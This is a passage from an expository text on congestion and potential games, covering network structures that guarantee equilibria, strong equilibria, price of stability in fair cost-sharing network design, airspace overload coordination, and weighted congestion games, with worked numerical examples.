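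Milchtaich also uses private unavoidable roads to simplify notation. If drivers have different origins and destinations, we can add one common origin and one common destination. Each driver then gets a private road from the common origin to their own origin, and another from their own destination to the common one. Any network game can be rewritten this way, including those without an equilibrium, so private unavoidable roads alone don't guarantee an equilibrium.

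### Networks that guarantee an equilibrium

Conditions can also restrict the road network instead of the individual players' strategies. Milchtaich (2006), in *The Equilibrium Existence Problem in Finite Network Congestion Games*, asked which networks with one origin and one destination guarantee an equilibrium when players differ in size or in their cost functions. The costs may be any functions that never fall as load rises.

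Such a guarantee is useful because checking whether a single game has an equilibrium can be hard. In *On the complexity of pure Nash equilibria in player-specific network congestion games* (2007), Ackermann and Skopalik prove that this problem is NP-complete for player-specific costs, even with two players. Milchtaich gives a proof that also covers players of different sizes. It starts with a small game whose only equilibrium would disappear if the cost of one road rose slightly. To reach that road, the players must cross a second network, where sharing an edge adds to their costs. The equilibrium remains only if they can cross without sharing an edge, and deciding whether two such routes exist is NP-complete.

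Milchtaich (2015) determined which networks guarantee the finite improvement property when players differ in size and some roads may be closed to some players, assuming that a larger player never has more available routes than a smaller one. Every such game on a network has the property if and only if the network consists of parallel roads, possibly with one unavoidable road before them, one after them, or both. Extra junctions along a road make no difference. The argument for parallel roads is the same as for games in which each player chooses a single resource.

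Even two sets of parallel roads joined end to end can allow an improvement cycle. In Milchtaich's example, players of sizes 1 and 2 each choose road 1 or 2 for the first stretch and road 3 or 4 for the second. At load x, each user's cost is √x on roads 1 and 2 and 0.35x on roads 3 and 4. Suppose the small player takes roads 1 and 3 and the large player takes 1 and 4. The small player can lower its cost from about 2.08 to 2.05 by switching to 2 and 4. The large player can then lower its cost from about 2.46 to 2.43 by switching to 2 and 3. The small player and then the large player can now switch back to their original roads, each gaining the same amount as before, which completes the cycle.

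Each stretch on its own has the finite improvement property. But the small player's first move saves about 0.73 on the first stretch and costs 0.70 more on the second, so it is an improvement overall but not on the second stretch. A generalized ordinal potential reflects only whether a move is an improvement, not the size of the improvement, so the potentials for the two stretches cannot simply be added. If each stretch had an exact potential, their sum would be an exact potential for the whole game. The game still has equilibria, in which the players share no road, because equilibria of the two stretches can be combined.

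In another of Milchtaich's examples, three drivers can either take a common road and then go left or right, or avoid it by taking a bypass for the whole journey. Drivers 1 and 2 have size 1, and driver 3 has size 2. At load x, the common road costs 8x − x², left costs 8x, right costs 3x + 6, and the bypass costs 32.75 − 9/x. None of these costs falls as the load rises from 1 to 4. At the start, drivers 1 and 2 go left and driver 3 goes right.

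| Driver who moves | Change of route | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left to right | 32 | 31 |
| 2 | Left to bypass | 24 | 23.75 |
| 3 | Right to bypass | 30 | 29.75 |
| 1 | Right to left | 16 | 15 |
| 2 | Bypass to left | 29.75 | 28 |
| 3 | Bypass to right | 28.25 | 28 |

After six improving moves, every driver is back on their original route. Without the bypass, all three drivers would have to use the common road, and every sequence of improving moves would end.

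This network nevertheless guarantees an equilibrium. Milchtaich proves that the networks with this guarantee are essentially of two kinds. The first is any number of parallel roads, and the second is three parallel roads with one or both ends of one road moved to points along the others. In the example, the right-hand road starts partway along the route that goes left. If the moved road's two ends lie on different routes, the result is the Wheatstone network, two routes with a crossroad between them. Adding any road to a network of the second kind removes the guarantee, but joining several networks of either kind end to end preserves it.

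The existence proof again removes a term that the mover cannot influence. It subtracts the cost that driver i would incur on the common road, given the others' choices, from i's cost on every route. Going left or right then has only the cost of that branch, and the bypass has its original cost minus the subtracted amount. If more of the others take the bypass, fewer are on the common road, so the subtracted amount does not rise and the net cost of the bypass does not fall. This gives a similar game on three parallel roads, in which part of the cost of the bypass depends only on its other users. Milchtaich proves that such a game with three parallel roads always has an equilibrium, though it may have improvement cycles, and that with four roads it may have no equilibrium.

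The problem was unsolved in 2015, and appears to be still open, for players who differ in size but can use every road, and for players of equal size with player-specific costs. In both cases, parallel roads and the altered three-road networks guarantee an equilibrium, but the full list of networks that do so is unknown. If players differ in both size and cost functions, two parallel roads always have an equilibrium, but three may not, even with only three players.

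### Fast convergence for identical drivers

The network with the common road and bypass is extension-parallel. We can build any extension-parallel network from single roads by repeatedly adding a single road before or after an existing extension-parallel network, or placing two such networks in parallel. Every route in the resulting network contains at least one road that belongs to no other route.

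This shape does not guarantee an equilibrium when players have different sizes. Milchtaich's 2006 paper gives a counterexample with sizes 1, 2 and 4. With identical drivers, Rosenthal's theorem already guarantees an equilibrium, and the shape limits how long it takes to reach one. Fotakis's *Congestion Games with Linearly Independent Paths* (2009) considers n drivers with the same origin, destination and available routes, and costs that never fall with load. If each driver who moves switches to a best available route, nobody moves more than once, so they reach an equilibrium within n moves. This is because a driver who already has a best route still has one after another driver makes such a switch.

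In the earlier six-move example, suppose all three drivers have size 1. Driver 1 initially pays 31, and would pay 27 after switching to the right or 23.75 after switching to the bypass. Once driver 1 takes the bypass, driver 2 pays 20, driver 3 pays 21, and nobody can improve, so one best response is enough to reach an equilibrium. On some other networks, even drivers with the same origin and destination may need exponentially many best responses to reach one.

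Fujishige, Goemans and colleagues, in *Congestion Games Viewed from M-convexity*, explain the fast convergence through the structure of Rosenthal's potential. For any two roads in an extension-parallel network, either no route uses both, or every route that uses one also uses the other. Because costs never fall, each road's contribution to Φ is a convex function of its load. Together, these make Φ an M-convex function of the numbers of drivers on the routes, where M-convexity is a version of convexity for whole-number choices. A greedy algorithm can minimise such a function by adding drivers one at a time, each on the route that makes Φ lowest. Because Φ is an exact potential, that route is also the driver's best response. Fotakis also proves that every equilibrium of such a game minimises Φ.

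### Groups of drivers who switch together

A potential tracks the change in a player's cost when that player moves alone, so it does not rule out gains from a joint move. Suppose two drivers travel over two stretches. On each stretch, a driver can take a main road, where each user's cost is the square of the number of users, or a detour that costs 5. In the only equilibrium, both drivers take both main roads, and each has a total cost of 4 + 4 = 8. A driver who took a detour alone would have a cost of 5 instead of 4 on that stretch. But if one driver takes the first detour and the other takes the second, each driver's total cost falls to 1 + 5 = 6, although Rosenthal's potential rises from 10 to 12.

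An outcome is a strong equilibrium if no group of players can lower every member's cost by changing strategies together. The two-stretch game has no strong equilibrium. Holzman and Monderer (2014), in *Strong equilibrium in network congestion games*, determine which networks guarantee one for identical drivers. The table includes an earlier result by Holzman and Law-yone for rising costs and a shared origin and destination. In each case, exactly the networks listed guarantee a strong equilibrium.

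| Origins and destinations | Costs never fall with load | Costs never rise with load |
|---|---|---|
| Same origin, same destination | Extension-parallel | All networks |
| Same origin, any destinations | Extension-parallel | Series-parallel |
| Any origins, any destinations | Extension-parallel | Multiextension-parallel |

We can build a series-parallel network from single roads by repeatedly joining networks end to end or in parallel. In a multiextension-parallel network, at least one side of every end-to-end join must be a single road or a set of parallel roads. The two-stretch network satisfies this condition, but it is not extension-parallel because neither side of its join is a single road.

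Falling costs make a strong equilibrium easier to guarantee because users of the same road help each other. If all drivers have the same origin and destination, they can all take the route with the lowest cost when everyone uses it. No other outcome gives any driver a lower cost. If their destinations differ, they may be unable to share a whole route, so whether a strong equilibrium is guaranteed depends on the shape of the network.

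When costs rise with the number of users on an extension-parallel network, every equilibrium is strong, but this need not be true when costs fall. Suppose two drivers choose between roads A and B, and each road costs 2 for a lone user. If both drivers use the same road, the cost to each is 0 on A and 1 on B. Both taking B is an equilibrium, because a driver who switched alone would face a cost of 2. It is not strong, because both would gain by switching to A together.

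The costs must also either all rise or all fall as more drivers use a road. Holzman and Monderer consider two drivers choosing between two parallel roads. The first road costs 0 for a driver alone and 2 each if both use it, while the second costs 3 for a driver alone and 1 each if both use it. Each driver prefers the first road whatever the other does, so both take it at a cost of 2 each. Switching together would reduce that to 1 each, so even two parallel roads can lack a strong equilibrium.

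Unavoidable roads do not affect a single player's incentives, but they can affect a group's. Holzman and Monderer consider extending each driver's journey with fixed routes to a common origin and destination, and adjusting the costs to allow for the extra traffic. An equilibrium of the original game remains one in the extended game, but a joint move that benefits a whole group in the original game may not do so in the extended one. A driver cannot change their own cost on an unavoidable road by switching routes, but another member of the group can raise it by moving onto that road.

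## Building costs split equally, and costs that everyone bears

When the users of a link split its price equally, each pays less as others join. This game has an exact potential, but the potential differs from the total cost, and players may abandon the cheapest outcome. A game in which every player bears the whole cost of the system also has an exact potential, which is that cost itself, so the cheapest outcome is stable.

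### Dividing the price of a link

In *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues study players who build a network together. Each link e has a fixed price cₑ. Each player chooses a set of links that connects certain points, such as a path from a common source to the player's home. If k players use link e, each pays cₑ/k, and nobody pays for unused links.

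This is one of Rosenthal's congestion games, with costs that fall as load rises, and Rosenthal's sum for a link with k users is cₑ + cₑ/2 + … + cₑ/k. Writing H(k) for 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, and kₑ for the number of users of link e, we get the potential

Φ(s) = Σₑ cₑ H(kₑ).

Suppose three players each need a connection to the same source. Player 1 can build a private route at a cost of 1, player 2 at 1/2 and player 3 at 1/3. They can also share a common route that costs 1.02 in total. The total cost is lowest when all three share the common route, but this outcome is not stable.

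| Players on the common route | Each pays there | Next improving move | Total cost | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.34 | Player 3 leaves and pays 0.333 | 1.020 | 1.870 |
| 1, 2 | 0.51 | Player 2 leaves and pays 0.5 | 1.353 | 1.863 |
| 1 | 1.02 | Player 1 leaves and pays 1 | 1.853 | 1.853 |
| None | – | None | 1.833 | 1.833 |

Each departure saves the mover very little (0.007, then 0.01, then 0.02) and raises the cost for those who remain. Φ falls only by the mover's saving. It can fall while the total cost rises because a link with three users contributes 11/6 of its price to Φ, and a link with one user contributes just its price.

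The last row is the only equilibrium. If k players are on the common route, at least one of them is numbered k or higher and could build a private route for at most 1/k, which is less than a 1.02/k share of the common route's cost.

### How much the best equilibrium can cost

The cheapest equilibrium in this example costs about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest outcome. Anshelevich and colleagues call this ratio the price of stability and use the potential to bound it. With n players, a link in use has between 1 and n users, so it contributes at least cₑ and at most cₑ H(n) to Φ. The potential of any outcome therefore lies between its total cost and H(n) times that cost.

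Now start from the cheapest outcome, s*, and let the players make improving moves until they reach an equilibrium s. Since Φ never rises on the way,

cost(s) ≤ Φ(s) ≤ Φ(s*) ≤ H(n) × cost(s*).

So some equilibrium costs at most H(n) times the optimum, and any sequence of improving moves from the optimum leads to such an equilibrium. H(n) grows slowly, from about 5.2 for a hundred players to 7.5 for a thousand. No smaller factor works for every game. With private routes costing 1, 1/2, …, 1/n and a common route costing slightly more than 1, the only equilibrium costs H(n), and its ratio to the optimum approaches H(n) as the common route's cost approaches 1.

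Other equilibria can be far worse. Suppose all n players travel between the same two points, and can use a link that costs 1 or a link that costs n. If they all use the expensive link, each pays 1. A player who switched alone would also pay 1, so nobody gains by switching, even though the network costs n times the optimum. No equilibrium can cost more than n times the optimum, because each player could switch to its route in the optimal network and pay at most that network's total cost.

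A low-cost equilibrium may also be hard to find. Anshelevich and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a game has an equilibrium below a given cost. In their construction, the players belong to three groups of equal size, and certain trios with one member from each group can share a link that costs 3. If we can divide all the players into such trios, there is an equilibrium in which each player pays 1, because a player who switched would pay 3 for another link alone. If we can't, every outcome has a higher total cost. Finding the lowest-cost equilibrium would therefore settle whether such a division exists, which is a known NP-complete problem.

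Sequences of improving moves can also be very long. Anshelevich and colleagues build a game whose players imitate a binary counter, with one player for each digit and two helpers who carry out the changes. Every move is a best response, but the number of moves grows exponentially with the number of players.

### Links that carry traffic both ways

The three-player example depends on one-way links. The common route consists of a link costing 1.02 from the source to a junction, and a free one-way link from the junction to each home. If the free links ran both ways, players 1 and 2 could travel to player 3's home over the link that costs 1/3, and from there through the junction to their own homes. All three would share that link and pay 1/9 each, and this outcome would be optimal and stable.

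The best equilibrium can still cost more than the optimum in a two-way network, but H(n) overstates by how much. Anshelevich and colleagues show that with two players and a common source, the exact bound on the ratio is 4/3, whereas H(2) is 3/2. Suppose each player's home has a direct link to the source costing 2, and a link between the two homes costs 1.01. The cheapest network uses one direct link and the link between the homes, for a total of 3.01. The player at the far end pays 1.01 + 1 = 2.01, so that player prefers a direct link at 2. Both players then use direct links, and the total is 4.

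*The price of stability for undirected broadcast network design with fair cost* (Bilò, Flammini and Moscardelli, 2020) proves that if every point in a two-way network has a player who wants a connection to the source, the factor stays below a constant, however many players there are. The proof does not cover networks in which some points have no player. *On the Price of Stability of Undirected Multicast Games* (Freeman, Haney and Panigrahi, 2016) calls that case the main open problem in the field.

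### Bulk prices and delays

The bound H(n) also holds when a link's total cost rises with its number of users, as long as each extra user adds less than the one before, as under a bulk discount. If a link with k users costs c(k) in total, it contributes c(1) + c(2)/2 + … + c(k)/k to Φ. The cost per user never rises as users join, so each of these k terms is at least c(k)/k and their sum is at least c(k). The link's total cost never falls as users join, so the i-th term, c(i)/i, is at most c(k)/i, and the sum is at most c(k) H(k). Φ again lies between the total cost of all links and H(n) times that cost, so the same argument applies.

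A player may also have a private cost that depends only on their own choice of route, such as the route's length. We can add this cost to Φ and keep the bound. Limits on how many players may use a link do not affect the argument either.

When delays grow with congestion, the cost per user rises as more players join, and Φ can be lower than the total cost. In the example of three players on a common link that costs 1.02, we can replace the private routes with a single road that costs nothing to build. The delay per user on this road is 1/3 with one user, 1/2 with two and 1 with three. The players leave the common link one by one, and Φ takes the same values as before, ending at 1.833. But each player now has a delay of 1, so their total cost is 3. With n players and a similar road, the only equilibrium costs almost n times the optimum, even though the game has an exact potential.

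Anshelevich and colleagues therefore limit how fast delays can grow. If each link's delay is a polynomial of degree d with nonnegative coefficients, the total delay is at most d + 1 times the delay part of Φ, and the best equilibrium costs at most (d + 1) H(n) times the optimum. For linear delays without building costs, the factor is 2, and they reduce it to 4/3 when all players start from the same source. An example with two drivers shows that 4/3 is the best possible. One road's delay equals its number of users, and the other's is always 2.01. Both drivers take the first road, for a total delay of 4, although the total would be 3.01 if they split up.

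### When every player bears the whole cost

Now suppose each of the three players who share a common route must bear the entire building cost, not only a share of the cost of the links they use. Each player's cost is then the total cost, so any move changes the mover's cost by exactly the change in the total. The total cost is therefore an exact potential, however it depends on the players' choices. This result does not require resources, equal users or balanced contributions on each link. It also holds if all players split the total cost equally, regardless of which links they use, but the potential is then one player's share.

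The outcome with the lowest total cost is always an equilibrium of such a game, because no player can lower the total by moving. In the example, all three players can stay on the common route at a total cost of 1.02. Player 3 no longer gains by leaving, because the new route would add 1/3 to the total and the common route would still cost 1.02.

This does not remove every bad equilibrium. If all three players start on their private routes, the total is 1.833. If player 1 alone switched to the common route, the total would rise to 1.853, and it would rise more if either of the others switched alone instead. They can lower the total only by switching together.

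### Flights and overloaded airspace

A player that cares about everyone's cost, but more about its own, lies between these cases. *Game-theoretic Regulated Decentralized Coordination for Airspace Sector Overload Mitigation* (Im, Delahaye and colleagues, 2025) studies such players in air traffic control. Airspace is divided into sectors, each of which can safely hold a limited number of aircraft. In the paper's model, each sector is a player that schedules certain flights and can delay each departure by 0 to 30 minutes in steps of five. A delayed flight passes through the same sectors later.

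A sector's overload at any moment is the number of aircraft above its capacity, or zero if there is room. Adding this up over time gives the sector's total overload Lᵢ. Player i's cost is

Jᵢ = Lᵢ + κ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Lⱼ,

where κ is a number from 0 to 1. At κ = 0, a player counts only the overload in its own sector. At κ = 1, every player's cost is the total overload of all sectors, which is therefore an exact potential.

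For smaller κ, we can write the cost as κ times the total overload plus (1 − κ) times Lᵢ. The first part has a potential, but the second may not. Suppose two neighboring sectors, North and South, can each hold one aircraft. North schedules a flight that is in North from minute 10 to 15 and in South from 15 to 20. South schedules a flight that is in South from minute 5 to 10 and in North from 10 to 15. A third aircraft, with a fixed schedule, is in South from minute 5 to 7. Each of the two flights can leave on time or ten minutes late.

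| North's flight | South's flight | Overload in North | Overload in South |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | On time | 5 | 2 |
| Late | On time | 0 | 2 |
| Late | Late | 5 | 0 |
| On time | Late | 0 | 5 |

At κ = 0, the rows form an improvement cycle. North delays its flight and cuts its overload from 5 to 0. South then delays its flight and cuts its overload from 2 to 0, but the two flights now meet in North. North goes back to leaving on time, which moves the conflict to South. South then also goes back to leaving on time, which restores the first row. The game has no pure equilibrium and no potential of any kind.

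South's first move saves 2 in South and adds 5 in North, so once κ reaches 0.4 the move is no longer an improvement and this cycle disappears. But an exact potential requires the four changes in the mover's cost to sum to zero, and their sum, −15(1 − κ), is zero only at κ = 1.

The trouble comes from the point at which a sector fills up. An extra aircraft adds nothing to the overload while there is room, and a full unit once there is none, so the effect of a player's flight depends on where the others have put theirs. If a sector is overloaded at a certain moment both before and after a move, however, each aircraft counts for exactly one unit there, whatever the others do. As long as moves leave the set of overloaded sectors and times unchanged, a player can change its own sector's overload only by the time that its own flights spend there. As with drivers whose optional roads are separate,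 we can then add these terms together. Let Mⱼ be the total time that sector j's own flights spend in it while it is overloaded. Im and colleagues show that, under this condition,

Φ = κ Σⱼ Lⱼ + (1 − κ) Σⱼ Mⱼ

changes by exactly the change in the mover's cost. In the example, every move changes which sectors are overloaded and when, so this result doesn't apply.

Im and colleagues therefore add a rule that no player may create an overload at a place and time where there was none. The set of overloaded sectors and times can then never grow, and it can shrink only finitely many times. While this set stays the same, each improving move lowers Φ. So if we rank outcomes first by the number of overloaded sector-times and then by Φ, every permitted improving move leads to a lower-ranked outcome, and play must stop. The result is an equilibrium only with respect to permitted moves. In the example,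 play stops after North delays its flight. South could still gain by delaying its own, but the rule forbids this because it would create a new overload in North, so South is left with an overload of 2.

### What happened with real flight data

Im and colleagues tested their method on one month of flights through the 28 sectors of the Brest region in France, with every sector's capacity set first at 10 aircraft and then at 7. The sectors took turns choosing their best permitted schedules. The researchers compared the results with a central optimizer that could reschedule every flight, and with a first-come-first-served rule that takes flights in order of departure and delays any that would cause an overload. The table gives the average reduction in overload.

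| Method | Capacity 10 | Capacity 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Sectors choose, κ = 0 | 71% | 51.2% |
| Sectors choose, κ = 0.000001, 0.5 or 1 | 99.0–99.3% | 80.2–80.6% |
| First come, first served | 98.0% | 77.6% |
| Central optimizer | 100% | 88.2% |

Almost all of the improvement came from making κ positive at all. At κ = 0.000001, a sector never accepts even one more second of overload by one aircraft in its own airspace, however much this would help the other sectors. The other sectors' overload only breaks ties between schedules that are equally good for the sector itself. This tie-breaking was still enough to match the results at κ = 1, where the game has an exact potential without any extra rule.

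Even at κ = 1, the sectors did not remove all the overload at capacity 10, although the central optimizer found a schedule without any. A schedule without overload has the lowest possible potential, but play can stop at another schedule, either because no single sector can improve it or because the rule blocks the moves that would. All the runs in which sectors chose their own schedules used the rule, so they do not show how often play would cycle without it.

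When κ was positive, the sectors took about 1.3 to 1.5 seconds of computing time at capacity 10, compared with 7.9 seconds for the central optimizer. At capacity 7, the optimizer took more than 60 times as long as the sectors. In a larger test, with 10,000 flights across Europe and with countries as the players, the optimizer took 622 seconds, compared with 64 for the players at κ = 1.

The schedules also contained many unnecessary delays, because the cost function ignores delay. At capacity 7, flights left 14 minutes late on average with positive κ, compared with 3.7 minutes under first come, first served. A further round of optimization cut the average to 2.5 minutes without adding to any sector's overload, but the resulting schedule need not be an equilibrium.

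### When the buyer pays and others use the link free

In the network design game, everyone who uses a link helps to pay for it. Bui-Xuan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Universal Temporal Reachability*, study a game in which the buyer pays the full price and everyone else can use the link free. The players are the points of a network, and each can buy a link to any other player at a price of α. The buyer chooses the single time at which the link works, and it works in both directions. A route is usable only if the times of its links strictly increase along the way. A player's cost is the total price of the links it buys plus, for each other player, the number of links on its shortest usable route to that player. If it has no usable route to some player, its cost is infinite.

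Bui-Xuan and colleagues show that best responses can cycle whenever α is at least 3. In their example, only three of the nine players ever move. We can call them 1, 3 and 5, and the player they all want to reach u. At the start, players 1 and 5 each have their own link to u, active at time 3, and player 3 has none.

| Move | Player | Best response | Players with a link to u afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
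| 1 | 1 | Drops its link | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | Buys a link | 3, 5 |
| 3 | 5 | Drops its link | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | Buys a link | 1, 3 |
| 5 | 3 | Drops its link | 1 |
| 6 | 5 | Buys a link | 1, 5 |

Player 1 can drop its link because it can still reach u by going through player 6 to player 5 and then using player 5's link. This route has three links instead of one, so player 1's distance to u rises by 2, but it saves α, which is at least 3. Once player 5 has dropped its own link, player 1 buys again. The other moves follow the same pattern: player 5 drops its link when player 3 has one, and player 3 drops its link when player 1 has one.

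If the other players keep their choices fixed, these three players have no stable combination of choices. Each wants its own link exactly when the player it relies on has none, so stability would require players with and without links to alternate around a ring of three, which is impossible. Six improving moves return every link to where it started, and this cycle rules out every kind of potential. The cycle remains even if players must choose their best available move, because every move in it is already a best response.

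Because of the payment rule, no single function can record both players' incentives. If players 1 and 5 split the price of a link they both used, each would save the other the same amount, α/2, by joining. But when the buyer pays the full price, player 5's link saves player 1 from buying one, while player 1's use of it saves player 5 nothing. Player 5 therefore ignores the loss to player 1 when it drops the link.

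The game does have equilibria. In one, every pair of players has a direct link, and all links are active at time 1. Links can be combined into a path only if their times increase, so no two of these links can be combined, and a player who dropped one would lose all contact with the player at the other end.

The cycle extends one in *Temporal Network Creation Games* (Bilò, Cohen and colleagues, 2023), where the time of each possible link is fixed in advance. Players there pay 1 for each link and a large penalty for each player they cannot reach, and route length doesn't matter. In both cycles, the same three players take turns adding and dropping their links in the same order.

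The problem does not depend on timing either. In *On Dynamics in Selfish Network Creation* (2012), Kawald and Lenzner give best-response cycles for permanent links that the buyer pays for in full. One cycle has six networks and occurs when α is between 7 and 8 and players care about their total distance to everyone else. Another has four networks and occurs when α is between 1 and 2 and players care about their distance to the farthest player. *The Max-Distance Network Creation Game on General Host Graphs* (2014) adds that play can cycle even if every player regularly gets a chance to improve.

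Bui-Xuan and colleagues suggest, but do not analyze, a variant in which two players who both request the link between them at the same time split its price. Rosenthal's potential would not automatically apply, because a third player could still use the link without paying, whereas players in the equal-split game of Anshelevich and colleagues pay towards every link on their routes. Charging only some of a link's users does not guarantee an equilibrium in general. Anshelevich and colleagues describe an earlier model in which players could offer to pay any fraction of any link's price. Some of its games had no pure equilibrium, and in many of those that did, some players paid little or nothing.

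## Cars and trucks on the same roads

Some games with cars and trucks have a potential even if every road is open to every vehicle. Whether a game has one depends on how each road's cost changes with its load, which in these weighted congestion games is the total size of the vehicles using it.

Let dᵢ be the size of player i. On a road with load x, player i's cost is dᵢ × c(x), so a truck of size 2 has twice the cost of a car of size 1 on the same road. The earlier examples with cars and trucks gave every vehicle on a road the same cost. Both conventions lead to the same improving moves and equilibria, since multiplying all of a player's costs by its size doesn't change which strategies it prefers. But if sizes differ, an exact potential under one convention is only a weighted potential under the other.

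### Costs that rise in a straight line

Suppose a car of size 1 and a truck of size 2 are the only vehicles using a road. The table shows how much each adds to the other's cost when it joins the road.

| Cost per unit of size at load x | Car alone | Car with truck | Increase | Truck alone | Truck with car | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| x² | 1 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 18 | 10 |

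Contributions balance if the cost equals the load, but not if it equals the load squared. They balance for every affine cost function c(x) = ax + b. When player j arrives, the cost per unit of size rises by adⱼ, so player i's cost rises by adᵢdⱼ. Player i's arrival raises player j's cost by the same amount, whoever else is on the road. Every weighted congestion game with affine costs therefore has an exact potential.

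As before, we can find it by letting the users of each road arrive one at a time and adding up their costs on arrival. Each pair of users contributes a times the product of their sizes, and each user also contributes adᵢ² + bdᵢ. If Lᵣ is the load on road r, the total is

Φ(s) = Σᵣ [½aᵣ(Lᵣ² + Σᵢ dᵢ²) + bᵣLᵣ],

where the inner sum covers the users of r. If all players have size 1, this is Rosenthal's potential. For example, suppose road A costs x per unit of size and road B costs x + 1.

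| Car's road | Truck's road | Car's cost | Truck's cost | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| B | A | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| A | B | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| B | B | 4 | 8 | 10 |

If both vehicles start on A and the car switches to B, its cost and Φ both fall by 1. If the truck switches instead, its cost stays at 6 and Φ stays at 7.

### Exponential costs and fixed weights

Many games have no exact potential because two players add different amounts to each other's costs. Dividing each player's costs by a fixed weight may make these amounts equal. This can work only if the ratio between the two amounts is the same on every road, whoever else is there. The next table compares costs of 2ˣ and x² when other vehicles are already on the road.

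| Load from other vehicles | 2ˣ: increase for car | 2ˣ: increase for truck | x²: increase for car | x²: increase for truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| 1 | 12 | 16 | 12 | 14 |
| 2 | 24 | 32 | 16 | 18 |

With costs of 2ˣ, the ratio is always 3:4, so dividing the car's costs by 3 and the truck's by 4 balances every row. With costs of x², the ratio changes from 4:5 to 6:7 to 8:9, so no single pair of weights balances every row.

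The same method works for any exponential cost function c(x) = ae^(φx) + b. If φ is positive, we can give player i the weight

wᵢ = dᵢ / (1 − e^(−φdᵢ)).

Suppose player i's arrival brings the load to L. Its cost divided by its weight is then a(e^(φL) − e^(φ(L − dᵢ))) + b(1 − e^(−φdᵢ)). When we add these amounts over all arrivals, the intermediate exponential terms cancel, leaving

Φ(s) = Σᵣ [aᵣ(e^(φLᵣ) − 1) + bᵣ Σᵢ (1 − e^(−φdᵢ))].

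If φ is negative, the same formulas work after we reverse the signs of the weights and of Φ. The roads may have different values of a and b, but they must have the same φ because the weights depend on it.

With costs of 2ˣ, the weights are 2 for the car and 8/3 for the truck. Suppose both start on road A, and road B has the same cost function. If the car switches to B, its cost falls from 8 to 2. If the truck switches instead, its cost falls from 16 to 8. Either way, Φ falls by 3, which is the fall in cost divided by the vehicle's weight (6 divided by 2 for the car, 8 divided by 8/3 for the truck).

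### Why other cost functions give no such guarantee

Harks, Klimm and Möhring (2011), in *Characterizing the Existence of Potential Functions in Weighted Congestion Games*, consider all the weighted congestion games whose roads use cost functions from a given set of continuous functions. They prove that all these games have a weighted potential if and only if the functions in the set are all affine, or all exponential with the same φ. The games all have an exact potential only in the affine case.

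The proof for exact potentials starts from balanced contributions. For players of sizes p and q, on a road where the others' load is T, the condition is

p[c(T + p + q) − c(T + p)] = q[c(T + p + q) − c(T + q)].

If p and q differ, the condition means that the points on the cost curve at loads T + p, T + q and T + p + q lie on a straight line. If a cost function violates the condition for some p, q and T, we can assign it to a common road and let two players of sizes p and q each choose between that road and a private one. A third player of size T always uses the common road. The first two players can affect each other only on the common road, where the condition fails, so the game has no exact potential.

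The condition must therefore hold for all sizes. Dividing by q and letting q shrink to zero gives

p × c′(T + p) = c(T + p) − c(T),

so the slope at any load equals the average slope since any lower load. Only a straight line has this property.

In a particular game, the condition has to hold at only a few loads. Harks and colleagues give an example with three players of sizes 1, 2 and 5. The cost per unit of size is 0, 5 and 10 at loads 1, 2 and 3, falls to 8 at load 5, and is 10 at loads 6, 7 and 8. The required points lie on straight lines. For example, the costs 0, 8 and 10 at loads 1, 5 and 6 lie on one line. Every game with these three players and this cost function has an exact potential, although the cost rises, falls and rises again.

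For weighted potentials, the proof uses players of sizes 1 and 2, in some small unit, and other players of total size m. Let g(m) be the increase in c when the load grows from m to m + 1. The large player's arrival raises the small player's cost by g(m + 1) + g(m + 2), and the small player's arrival raises the large player's cost by 2g(m + 2). If one pair of weights balances these effects for every m, each step g(m + 2) must be the same multiple of the step before it. The cost function is then affine if the steps are equal, and exponential if they grow or shrink by a constant factor. Since the unit can be arbitrarily small, a continuous cost function must be affine or exponential throughout. The multiple depends only on the two players' weights, so it must also be the same on every road. Except for roads with constant cost, this rules out mixing affine and exponential roads, or exponential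 roads with different values of φ.

The argument works only if there are other players whose load can vary. Harks and colleagues show that if at most two players can use any road, many more cost functions guarantee a weighted potential. Each road's cost only has to have the form a × m(x) + b, where m is the same strictly rising or strictly falling function for every road. With costs of x², for instance, the car and the truck always affect each other in the ratio 8 to 10, so weights of 4 and 5 work on every road.

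### When the equilibrium disappears too

A game without a weighted potential may still have an equilibrium. But Harks and Klimm (2012) show in *On the Existence of Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games* that, for games with three or more players, a set of continuous cost functions guarantees an equilibrium if and only if the functions are all affine, or all exponential with the same φ. These are also the only sets that guarantee the finite improvement property.

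Costs that rise at some loads and fall at others can prevent an equilibrium even with two players and two identical roads. Suppose a car has size 1, a truck has size 2, and the cost per unit of size is 1 at load 1, 3 at load 2 and 2 at load 3. The car's cost per unit is 1 alone and 2 with the truck, so it does better alone. The truck's is 3 alone and 2 with the car, so it does better sharing. As in matching pennies, one player always gains by switching roads. Harks and Klimm prove that every continuous cost function that isn't monotone creates the same conflict for some pair of sizes. Identical drivers can't have this conflict, because either both prefer to share a road or neither does.

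But monotone costs are not enough. In Harks and Klimm's example, six roads each cost x³ per unit of size. A car of size 1 takes either roads 1, 2 and 3 or roads 4, 5 and 6. A truck of size 2 takes either roads 1, 2 and 4 or roads 3, 5 and 6. A bus of size 1 always takes roads 3 and 4. So the car and the truck always share either two roads without the bus or one road with it.

Meeting the truck on two roads without the bus adds 2 × (27 − 1) = 52 to the car's cost, while meeting it on one road with the bus adds 64 − 8 = 56. The truck's cost rises by 2 × 2 × (27 − 8) = 76 in the first case and 2 × (64 − 27) = 74 in the second. So the car prefers to meet on the two roads without the bus, and the truck prefers to meet on the one road with it. Each can get the kind of meeting it prefers by changing its route. Suppose the car starts on roads 1, 2 and 3, and the truck on roads 1, 2 and 4.

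| Vehicle that moves | New roads | Where car and truck now meet | Its cost before | Its cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 3, 5, 6 | Road 3, with the bus | 162 | 160 |
| Car | 4, 5, 6 | Roads 5 and 6 | 66 | 62 |
| Truck | 1, 2, 4 | Road 4, with the bus | 162 | 160 |
| Car | 1, 2, 3 | Roads 1 and 2 | 66 | 62 |

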